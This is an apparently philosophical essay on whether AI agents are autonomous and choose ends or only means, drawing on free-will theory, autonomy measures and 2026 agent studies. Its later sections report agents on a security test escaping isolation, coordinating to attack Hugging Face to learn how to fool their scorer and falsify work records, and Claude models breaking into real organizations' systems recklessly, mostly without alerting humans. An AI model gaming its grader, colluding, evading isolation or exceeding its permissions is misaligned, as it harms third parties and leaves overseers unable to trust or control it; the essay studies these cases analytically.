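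Variant (a) causes a different problem. The agent does all its own planning, as at level 4, but it seeks approval for every roll of tape. Level 4 agents seek approval only for consequential actions, so this suggests a lower level. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve requests automatically. An owner who clicks yes without reading is effectively an observer.

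### The need for a unit or a threshold

Critics can object that a scale leaves the original question open, because we still need to know which level is enough for an agent to count as autonomous. The levels also give only a ranking. Nobody can say whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, so we can't call a level 4 agent twice as autonomous as a level 2 one.

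Huber tried to define a unit of autonomy for agents whose software explicitly represents beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. He gave each of these four a separate score, which is the number of layers of reasoning or representation between an outside influence and the part of the agent it might change. Each layer of reasoning gives the agent a chance to examine incoming information and reject it. If there are several routes in, the score is based on the shortest. A score of zero means that outsiders can alter the agent directly, and an infinite score means that they can't influence it at all. More autonomy isn't always better, since Huber remarks that an agent with an infinite score would probably be completely sociopathic.

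Huber bases the unit on a sensible idea, Castelfranchi's "double filter". An agent with this filter must reason about outside information before accepting it, and outside influences can change its goals only by changing its beliefs. A warehouse agent with such a filter wouldn't abandon supply just because a rival told it to.

But counting layers doesn't measure how good the filter is. Huber counts every stage at which information takes on a new meaning, including each stage of processing an image. If the warehouse agent turned each supplier's message into a summary, the summary into a table and the table into a belief, it would score higher than an agent that read the message once and checked it against the delivery records, even though the second agent would be harder to fool.

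Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy with a test they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user starts to approve or reject its actions, as at level 4, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needed to succeed. Testers can save time by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

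Suppose the testers require the warehouse agent to prevent shortages on 95 percent of working days. In variant (a), it fails the first round because no order goes out unless someone clicks, and it passes once someone does. That puts it at level 4, which settles a case that the level descriptions left open. The base-case agent passes without help, so it is rated level 5, even though the owner keeps powers that level 5 is supposed to exclude. The test measures how much help an agent needs, so it can't detect authority that nobody uses.

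The result also depends on the success rate the testers require. If the base-case agent prevents shortages on 97 percent of days, it is at level 5 when they require 95 percent and at a lower level when they require 99. Critics can fairly say that this approach still needs a threshold, but sets it in the test instead of the definition.

Defenders of degrees can answer that many useful concepts work this way. People can tell that one soup is saltier than another without a unit of saltiness, and how much salt is too much depends on who will eat it. Similarly, people can see without a number that the warehouse agent has more autonomy from the owner about its orders in the base case than in variant (a), and still more in variant (b). Where to draw the line between autonomous and not depends on why someone is asking. A packer who wants to know whom to complain to about the tape may draw it in a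 different place from an engineer deciding how often to check the logs.

We can compare how autonomous two systems are if we hold fixed whom they are autonomous from and in what matters. Comparisons across several dimensions often give no overall ranking. Reynolds's flock is high on self-organization and has no capacity for reflection, while an old-fashioned program that edits its own explicit rules may be the reverse. Without a way to weigh Boden's dimensions against one another, neither is more autonomous overall. That seems acceptable, since we can describe both systems fully without ranking them.

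The threshold objection is harder to answer when it comes from philosophers who think that setting one's own goals differs in kind from choosing means. More discretion over tape would not have given the clerk the power to resign. A relational theorist can agree and treat the power to give up a goal as a separate dimension of autonomy, as Castelfranchi does. But a philosopher who believes that autonomy is only the power to give up a goal will think the other dimensions measure something else.

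## Whether choosing from a fixed set of actions is free choice

Disputes about goals, histories and authority mostly don't concern step 1 of the four-step argument, that the agent's control unit selects its next action. The example stipulates this step. But suppose the agent needs tape and its goal is the lowest full cost, including wages for packers who would stand idle if the van came late. It estimates that an order would cost $1,150 from the supplier with the lowest prices, $1,020 from a punctual supplier and $1,080 from a third, so it orders from the punctual one. Given those options, estimates and goal, it would not have placed any other order. One could say that the agent chose its supplier, or that its design had already settled the outcome and the agent only calculated it.

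### What limits the agent's options

The agent's permissions limit it to a list of actions, but humans have limited options too. A chess player may make only legal moves, and we still say she chooses among them. Sanchis called his traveling software agent autonomous in its movements, although he had fixed its set of travel policies before it started. A limited list rules out choice only when it has a single item, and even a short list can lead to many outcomes. For example, the warehouse agent can write to a supplier, and no one could list everything it might write.

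The agent's surroundings limit it as well. *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) retells AI pioneer Herbert Simon's parable of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's route is complicated because the beach is full of obstacles, not because it has a complicated plan. The warehouse agent's purchases might look clever for the same reason if ports keep closing and a simple rule produces a different order each time. But much of the complexity of human behavior also comes from the surroundings. A commuter who takes four different routes in a snowy week may just be trying to get to work.

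Daniel Dennett's work on free will helps explain why these limits are compatible with choice. An agent can control what it does without controlling every force that acts on it, like Wheeler's soccer player in the wind. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) draws on Dennett to make the same point about the past. If free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, nobody could have it. For example, a judge who asks whether someone broke a contract freely doesn't ask whether that person chose their upbringing.

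The agent's objective is a stronger reason to doubt that it chooses than the limits set by its permissions and surroundings, because the objective ranks every option those limits leave open. Humans share this problem only in part. People have likes and dislikes they didn't choose, and these can make their decisions predictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know roughly what he will order in a restaurant. But most people don't have one ranking that covers everything they care about, and they sometimes act against the ranking they have.

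### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

Bello and Bridewell think the simplest agents do not "select" actions. In a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, a built-in rule, such as minimizing a cost function, determines the response to each situation. A deer has more control. When thirst draws her to a stream but the smell of a bear drives her towards the forest, she can respond to what might happen as well as to what is happening.

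People have even more control, because they can treat a rule as a norm, which they ought to follow but can break. Bello and Bridewell imagine a hungry man at a shop counter who has forgotten his wallet. He may take a sandwich without much thought, remember that stealing is wrong and walk away, or decide to steal it anyway. He might also think of a way to get the sandwich without stealing, such as asking to pay later.

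The warehouse agent is closest to the deer. It forecasts what would happen if it used each supplier, but it can't treat "lowest cost" as a norm and decide to break it. Bello and Bridewell would therefore deny it human-level agency, which in their view requires the ability to choose not to follow instructions. They don't seem to deny that it selects actions, though, since they discuss selection in Soar, a software architecture for building agents. When Soar's preferences don't determine which step to take, it simulates the options before picking one.

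The demand that a chooser could have done otherwise comes from a much older dispute. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, quotes List's statement of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Free will requires that more than one course of action is possible for the agent at the time.
2. Determinism implies that only one course of action is possible for the agent at the time.
3. So free will and determinism are incompatible.

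Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. A program that always takes the lowest estimate is deterministic in a limited sense, since its inputs fix its output. If determinism rules out free will, a human brain that obeyed deterministic laws would lack it too, so this argument gives no special reason to doubt machines. Adding a random component like Sanchis's wouldn't make the program's choices free, since randomness gives an agent no more control over what it does.

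Compatibilists believe that free will and determinism can both be real. According to List, almost 60 percent of the professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists. Some reject premise 2. On a view that goes back to David Hume, "she could have done otherwise" means roughly that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. More recent versions treat the ability to act as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. By this standard, the warehouse agent could have used the third firm, because it would have done so if it had judged that firm the cheapest.

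Wright reports that List and several other philosophers think this distorts what people ordinarily mean by "could". A man who is terrified of dogs would stroke one if he wanted to, but he can't bring himself to want to, and most people would say he can't stroke dogs. Similarly, the agent would pay more than it had to if it wanted to, but its objective prevents it from wanting to.

Other compatibilists reject premise 1. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative, using a kind of thought experiment now called a Frankfurt case. In a warehouse version, the owner secretly installs a filter that would redirect any order for tape to the punctual supplier. The agent picks that supplier anyway, so the filter never does anything. The order could not have gone to another supplier, but it came about exactly as it would have without the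 filter.

Dennett made a similar point about Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to renounce his criticisms. People regard this as a free choice even though Luther denied having an alternative. List disagrees with Dennett's reading and thinks Luther could have renounced his criticisms, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. On List's reading, there is a weaker case for calling the warehouse agent's choice free. Its values also leave it only one acceptable option, but unlike Luther, it may be unable to abandon them.

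### The same system at two levels of description

List accepts premise 1 and gives a different reason for rejecting premise 2. In his account, an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

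An agent meets the condition of causal control if it wouldn't have acted without its intention, and would still have acted with that intention in similar circumstances. The warehouse agent probably meets this condition. It wouldn't have sent the order without its plan to use the punctual supplier, and with that plan it would still have sent the order if, say, the stock count had been 390 rolls instead of 400.

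List distinguishes two levels of description to show that a deterministic system can have alternatives. The lower level covers every operation in the hardware, and the higher level covers what the agent believes and wants. Many hardware states can correspond to one higher-level state. For example, the agent might have seen the quotes and not yet ordered in both hardware state X, which always leads to an order from the punctual supplier, and hardware state Y, which always leads to an order from the third firm. The hardware state determines which order the agent places, but the agent's beliefs and goals are the same in X and Y, so both orders are possible at the higher level.

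In older compatibilist accounts, an agent's alternatives depend on what it would do if its psychological state were different. In List's account, the alternatives are open to the agent in its actual psychological state, which is why Sekatskaya (2024) calls them "actualist" in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in their 2004 paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" that whether something is an agent depends on the level of analysis, a view List quotes. Autonomy is one of their criteria for agency, so it depends on the level too. The warehouse agent is a mechanism with nothing left to decide at the level of individual calculations, but at the level where the owner deals with it, it compares suppliers and chooses one. Floridi and Sanders add that such agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", but they don't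 conclude that the agents have free will, which they seem to think requires special internal states. List thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because his requirements for free will are less demanding than theirs.

List argues that we should describe a system at the level that gives the best explanation, in response to the worry that anyone could make a system autonomous by describing it loosely enough. Political scientists explain votes by what people want, and they would learn very little from a record of every neuron that fired. If the best explanation of a system treats it as choosing between alternatives, we have good reason to think that it does choose.

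This standard excludes simple maximizers. List considers a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best one. We can describe it as choosing, but we can equally well describe it as a function that maps each position to the next, and this description may be simpler. He concludes that we shouldn't attribute free will to the chess computer, or to a thermostat. He would attribute free will to an AI system so complex that we couldn't practically explain its behavior without treating it as making choices. The warehouse agent, which reads shipping news and negotiates contracts, seems complex enough.

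But complexity doesn't by itself create alternatives. If the agent always takes the lowest estimate, and its beliefs include the estimates, then every hardware state that fits those beliefs leads to the same order. X and Y can't lead to different suppliers, so the agent has no alternative even at its own level. For the same reason, the chess computer has no alternatives, however elaborate its scoring is. List's two-level picture therefore works better for an agent whose beliefs and goals leave some decisions open. A general agent with several goals is more likely to be like this than one with a single objective.

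Another difficulty is that an explanation that is infeasible for us may be feasible for others. Suppose engineers developed a tool that predicted each of the agent's orders directly from its internal numbers. If the best available explanation determined whether the agent had free will, the agent would lose its free will when the tool became available. List can avoid this result because he allows that the explanation may be only evidence of free will, as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. The tool would then show that people had been wrong to think the agent had free will.

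Wright concedes that List's view is coherent and that a deterministic lower level can support a higher level with open alternatives. He objects that this doesn't address the traditional problem of free will. Economists, he argues, need only a thin idea of choice to model what people buy, and their success doesn't show that people have the kind of control that would justify blaming them. He also uses a thought experiment to argue that physical facts restrict what we can truly say is possible for a person, so determinism remains a worry at the level of agents.

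### Martela's two agents

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Frank Martela (2025) applies these conditions to agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. He asks whether they have functional free will, meaning that an observer has to assume they have goals, alternatives and guiding intentions to understand and predict what they do. He doesn't attribute physical free will to them, which would also require their intentions to alter the chain of physical causes.

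Martela considers Voyager, a real agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Aalto University's press release about the work, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, quotes him as finding that both "seem to meet all three conditions" and adds that he considers the result broadly applicable to current language-model agents.

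Voyager is stronger evidence than Spitenik, which is fictional and behaves however its inventor decides. Even so, the argument is persuasive about goals and intentions. The warehouse owner would find it hard to predict what her agent will do without assuming that it wants cheap supplies and believes a certain carrier is slow.

The argument is weaker on alternatives. To explain why the agent used the punctual supplier, we have to mention the other two, because it compared all three. But an agent can compare an option without being able to take it. A chess program may examine a move that loses its queen and reject it. We might cite that move to explain its play, though the program was never going to make it. Martela's observer needs to know which options the agent considered, but this doesn't settle whether the agent could have taken more than one of them.

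List also doesn't think it matters that many systems act only when someone prompts them. He compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not gone. A drone that watched a coastline for months and responded to unforeseen threats would be making choices over a long period, and the warehouse agent's year could be described the same way.

Step 1 requires only that the control unit select an action, not that it have free will. A selection can depend entirely on the selector's goal and information. If the agent's comparison of suppliers produces the order, a defender of the four-step argument can say that the agent selected an action and leave open whether the selection was free. Step 1 probably sounds like a larger claim than it is because "chose" suggests more than selection when people use it of each other.

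### Taking over control by learning

Whether the design settled the outcome also depends on how much of the ranking came from the designer. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent gains control only by learning. He accepts that an agent doesn't need reasons or intentions, but he requires that the mechanism producing its behavior be its own. He thinks the mechanism becomes the agent's own as experience shapes it.

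Räz's main example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker displays an arrow pointing left or right. At first the defender moves at random. Whenever it blocks an attack, a learning rule strengthens the connection between the arrow and the move, so it gradually learns which way to move for each arrow. He cites Dennett's similar view that designers can gradually hand control over to an artificial agent, even in a deterministic world.

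This is a reasonable account of the warehouse agent's supplier rankings, which come to depend on its own delivery records. By August, the designers would have to consult those records to find out which supplier it will prefer. But the designers of Räz's defender, not the defender itself, decided that blocking attacks counts as success, and they put that into the learning rule. Likewise, the warehouse agent can take over ranking suppliers while the owner's goal still determines what makes one supplier better than another.

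### Measuring self-determination

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, offered a tentative measure of autonomy that doesn't mention choice or free will. It compares a system's influence on its own next state with the influence of its environment. Let S be the system's present state, S' its next state and E the present state of the environment. In its simplest form, the measure is

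I(S'; S | E) = H(S' | E) − H(S' | S, E)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(S' | E) is how uncertain the next state is to someone who knows the environment, and H(S' | S, E) is how uncertain it is to someone who also knows the system's present state. The difference is the information the present state adds about the next state. The general version replaces E with a longer history of the environment.

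Four very small systems show how this works. In each, S and E are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

| System | Next state | H(S' given E) | H(S' given S and E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as E | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin flipper | Random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| XOR system | S XOR E | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
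| Oscillator | Opposite of S | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copier and the coin flipper both score zero, the copier because its environment determines everything it does, and the coin flipper because its own state has no influence on what it does next. The coin flipper's score supports the case against Sanchis's random component. If the oscillator tossed a coin half the time instead of switching, its score would fall from 1 bit to about 0.19.

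The measure therefore distinguishes self-determination from obedience and noise, but it doesn't detect choice. The oscillator, in effect a blinking light, has no goals and considers no options, yet it gets the highest score possible for a two-state system.

The XOR system is harder to interpret. Its next action can't be predicted at all from its own state or the environment alone, but the two together determine it completely. Bertschinger and colleagues warn that such cases are a problem for the measure, because we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) splits the score into a part that comes only from the system's state and a part that comes from combining that state with the environment. The oscillator's bit comes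 entirely from its state, while the XOR system's comes entirely from the combination.

Ingel and colleagues suggest that the part due to the system alone may be the better measure of autonomy, but they leave the question open. By that measure, the XOR system would score zero and the blinking light would have a perfect score. That ranking seems backwards for an agent, because responding to events in light of what one knows is closer to choosing than blinking is. When a port closes, for example, the warehouse agent's response depends on the closure and the agent's delivery records together.

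Autonomy is also harder to measure when an agent changes its own surroundings. This week's order affects next week's stock count, so it is unclear whether the agent or its environment produced a pattern in the orders and counts. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment when the system controls it completely, and they propose a causal version of the measure for cases where the influence runs both ways and the system's structure is known. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) uses a related measure, based on how much a variable's own past helps to predict its future once the past of outside variables is known.

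In practice, the score largely reflects memory. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, evolved small neural networks to follow a path. Networks that had to remember what the turn signals meant scored about 1 bit on a version of the measure, and those that didn't scored about 0. She notes that the remembered information probably came from the environment, so the score might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the past.

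Suppose a simple recorder stores the environment's last two random readings and drops the older one whenever a new one arrives. It scores 1 bit on the simplest measure, because its next state includes a reading it had already stored. If we also condition on the previous reading, it scores 0, because everything it stores came from outside. Albantakis thinks memory should still count to some extent, because it lets a system react to more than the present moment.

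The score also depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model may keep nothing between calls and rely on a file of notes. Counting the notes as part of the system can raise its score, because they can carry information from one step to the next. If they are counted as part of the environment, the score is zero, because the model's own state adds nothing. This is another reason to treat the warehouse agent as the whole deployed system, including its records.

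The formula also has no term for who set the system's goal. An assigned goal can still affect the score through the behavior it produces. Ingel and colleagues trained an agent to collect food on a grid of 25 squares. Its measured autonomy rose for most of training but fell as the agent approached the best strategy. They suggest that the best strategy leaves less room for variation.

In another experiment, their agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1 while the researchers hid some of the symbols. As they hid more, a larger share of the information about the agent's next state came from its own current state. But the researchers chose the task every time, even for the agents that relied most on memory. Likewise, the warehouse agent's score might rise during the year as it consults its records more often, but its goal would still be the one its owner set on 1 January.

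## Whether today's AI agents choose ends or only means

The warehouse agent keeps its January goal because the example stipulates it. Who sets the goals of the agents people use now is an empirical question, and research from 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence. Most of it concerns agents that write software or take security tests, so it may not apply to an agent that buys tape.

### How a current agent runs

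A general-purpose agent today is usually a large language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model only produces text or similar output. A program called the harness turns that output into actions and the results into something the model can read. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to tools and a memory. The harness can also pause the loop until a person approves an action, as in variant (a).

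Suppose the warehouse owner types "find out why we keep running out of tape". The model writes a request for the stock records, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the model's input. The count drops fastest on Mondays, so the model requests the packers' rota. After a dozen such steps it writes an explanation and stops. The model chose the subtasks, their order, the tools and when to stop, but people had already chosen which model to run, which records it could open, how much it could spend and what question it should answer.

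In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe the same division. People mostly set the goals of current agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. One of their examples is a domestic version of the warehouse agent, a robot that keeps someone's kitchen stocked. It would have to learn what the person eats, check the fridge, find suppliers, order what is missing and put it away. The robot would make many decisions while doing this, but it would not choose the goal of keeping the kitchen stocked.

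Chai and Railton don't think agency has to be limited in this way. Animals and people revise their end goals as well as their plans, and the more of an agent's responses are wired in, the less it can adapt to new circumstances. This suggests that changeable goals would be useful, but it doesn't show that any current agent has them. Chai and Railton also list seven capacities that make up agency. The last is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. One of those six is the capacity "to have or acquire goals", so an agent could do well on the whole list while pursuing a goal that somebody else assigned.

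When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They don't mean to imply understanding or intent. If we read "goal" the same way, saying that an agent wanted something describes a pattern in what it did and wrote. We can still ask whether an agent has taken up a new end, because a new end should change that pattern.

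### Who decides what, and for how long

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished, while execution decisions concerned matters such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

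This doesn't mean the agent chose 30 percent of the ends, because an approach is a means, and what to do in a given session is usually a step towards something else the user wants. If a shopkeeper asks for a faster website and the agent decides to shrink the pictures, it has made a planning decision without choosing an end. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, where agents may decide more.

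A typical instruction prompted about ten actions from the agent. Instructions from users whom the classifier rated as experts on their task prompted about twelve, and those from novices about five. The classifier based its ratings partly on how precisely users framed their directions, so users who are clear about the end seem able to leave more of the means to the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggested to the researchers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

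People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. In terms of the warehouse example, they moved from variant (a) towards the base case, where the owner approves nothing in advance but can step in.

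On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, so users still made some of the choices about means. Users also sometimes changed the requirements halfway through a task, which accounted for 5 percent of interruptions.

Anthropic's February study cites an estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The estimate uses the person's working time, not the agent's, to measure a task's difficulty, and newer models can do longer tasks. In security tests, agents have run by themselves for much longer than Claude Code users typically allow. The runs that Anthropic investigated in September 2026 each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours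 of active work.

All these figures measure operational autonomy. An agent that works on an assigned puzzle for 34 hours has no more say over its final goal than one that works on it for 45 seconds. But an agent that runs for a long time can form many instrumental goals, some of which may be far from what its principal wanted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages. Many of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and 700 joined the attack. For the investigation,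 two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

Nobody had asked the agents to do this. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness, but the makers of the test had unintentionally made many of the tasks impossible to solve that way. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject an answer they had reached improperly. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and many hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

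METR had an AI model identify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. These agents joined during the hour when the most agents did. Each could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 | Relation to passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 | A means of passing |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 | Mostly a means of passing |
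| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Useful for almost any goal |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 | Unclear |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 | Depends on the purpose of the work |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 | A means of passing |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 | Not obviously a means of passing |

The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, so the smaller differences may mean little, but it is clear enough that most of what the agents pursued was instrumental. They attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, which they wanted to do in order to pass. Their attempts at concealment fit this explanation, because they were trying to get past the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that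 the agents tried to falsify records of their work but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

But passing isn't quite the goal that OpenAI assigned. An agent that cared only about breaking in through the specified weakness would have gained nothing by fooling the scorer. It seems more likely that the agents started with passing as a final goal than that they adopted it later. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' skill to reinforcement learning with rewards that software can verify, and such training rewards an agent for passing a check. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so this is only a conjecture. If it is right, the agents had a goal that differed from their instructions, but they hadn't chosen it.

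The agents that helped their peers are harder to explain. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to others. One of them hesitated to end its run with much of its budget left. It finally reasoned that its own prospects might already be near zero, since it had seen an improperly obtained answer and expected the scorer to disqualify it. Another agent dropped a planned experiment because the risk to its own task seemed greater than the benefit to the group. So at least some agents weighed other agents' success against their own, though the first thought it had little to lose.

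An agent that cared only about its own result would have no reason to spend the rest of its run helping other agents unless it expected something in return. METR found very few explicit trades, and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Helping therefore looks more like a final goal than anything else the agents did. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could be where the goal came from. The agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions, which would mean they were mistaken about who their principal was. Luck and d'Inverno would count a built-in tendency to help as a motivation, so they would call the agents autonomous. Totschnig would want some sign that the agents had come to see other agents' success as worth pursuing.

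A few agents held back for ethical reasons. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. This is some evidence that they weighed other things besides passing, and an agent probably needs several concerns to judge one by another. But most agents that recognized the attack as out of scope carried on anyway. The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none did.

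### Assigned goals pursued recklessly

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests, with no cooperation between agents. Each model was instructed to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

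Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that favored carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task".

The researchers based this partly on reruns, in which they restarted a model from a point in an incident's record, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had said repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research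 model had stopped its attack when it realized the systems were real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September it thought this claim about the models' beliefs was too strong, because it was based only on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to the reasons in METR's table, which come from what the agents wrote. It is usually more informative to change the facts and see whether the behavior changes too. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

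A reckless agent could be said to have a goal of its own, depending on whether the limits on its actions count as part of the goal its owner assigned. Suppose the warehouse agent borrows money to buy tape, which its permissions forbid. If the limits are part of the goal, the agent has replaced that goal with supply at any cost, which nobody asked for. If they are separate, it is pursuing its owner's goal in a forbidden way. Both descriptions seem acceptable, and the choice between them is largely a matter of wording, but neither implies that the agent took up a new end along the way. Likewise, Anthropic's models sometimes tried to stop, but none of them turned to anything other than the exercise it had started with.

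Differences between models also suggest that the recklessness came from training. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate was about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Such a large difference would be surprising if each run had involved a fresh decision about what was worth pursuing.

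### Agents without an assigned task

All the agents in these incidents had a task, so anything else they pursued could have been a means to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an agent no task. In the two experiments described earlier, agents without a task set themselves projects, turned to philosophy or found ways to earn money. These results show that a model in a loop can come up with something to do without being told what to do.

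Experiments in which an agent with no assigned task starts a project don't show that it pursues the project for its own sake. The harness keeps calling the model, so the model has to produce something, and starting a project may be its best guess at what the experimenters want. The agent also gives up nothing by starting a project, because it has no assigned task to neglect. Taking up an activity for lack of anything else to do doesn't necessarily mean adopting a new purpose.

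An experimenter could learn more by offering an agent a choice of tasks and penalizing one of them. Suppose the agent may either order tape or compile freight prices, and it earns fewer points for compiling prices. If it keeps choosing to compile prices as the penalty rises, it has a preference that the points don't explain, and the experimenter can measure how strong that preference is. But the preference might still have come from training. The experimenter has also permitted both tasks, so the result wouldn't show whether the agent would compile freight prices after someone told it to order tape.

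### What would count as adopting a final goal

In variant (c), the owner notices in August that her agent is spending the purchasing budget on freight data. She could test whether the data is still a means to cheap supply by signing a contract that fixes all her freight prices until December and telling the agent about it. More data could then save her nothing. If the agent stops buying data, it wanted the data only as a means. If it keeps buying data while the tape runs out, it is pursuing something else at the expense of its assigned goal.

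The agent might have misunderstood its job, so she should also tell it plainly that the record of freight prices isn't part of the work. An agent that had only misread its instructions would stop. Opus 4.7 responded to this kind of correction. It went ahead less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

She would also need to know whether the goal is new. If she had saved a copy of the agent in July, she could give it the same budget and access to data. If the copy bought the data too, the agent had probably had this interest all along and only lacked the opportunity. If it bought tape, something had changed since July. She could give the copy the August experiences one at a time to find out which one caused the change. If the cause was a corrupted file or a rival's message, that would suggest a fault or tampering. The best evidence of goal autonomy would be a change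 that followed from information about what is worth doing, and that the agent would reverse if it met a good enough objection.

No set of tests could rule out every hidden purpose, whether in an agent or a person. The agent might be collecting freight prices because it expects its maker to reward it next year. But we believe a woman loves the piano for its own sake if she keeps playing when nobody pays her or listens, and it would be unreasonable to demand stronger evidence from an agent.

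Among the 2026 cases, the agents that helped their peers would be the most interesting to test in this way. An experimenter could convince one of them that it was likely to pass on its own, then see whether it still gave up its run for the others. METR couldn't do this with about 95 percent of the agents because they ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident.

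## What the answer changes in law, responsibility and risk

Suppose the owner runs these tests on her agent and shows the results to a robotics engineer and a follower of Kant. Both accept the results, but the engineer still calls the agent autonomous and the Kantian does not. They may disagree about the agent, or only about what "autonomous" means.

### Doing without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word in his 2011 article "Verbal Disputes". Both sides stop using the disputed word, say what they believe in other terms, and check whether they still disagree. William James had done much the same with a dispute he reported in 1907, about whether a man goes around a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping the tree between them. He is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west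 of it, but he always faces its belly. People who agree on these facts have no remaining disagreement about what happened.

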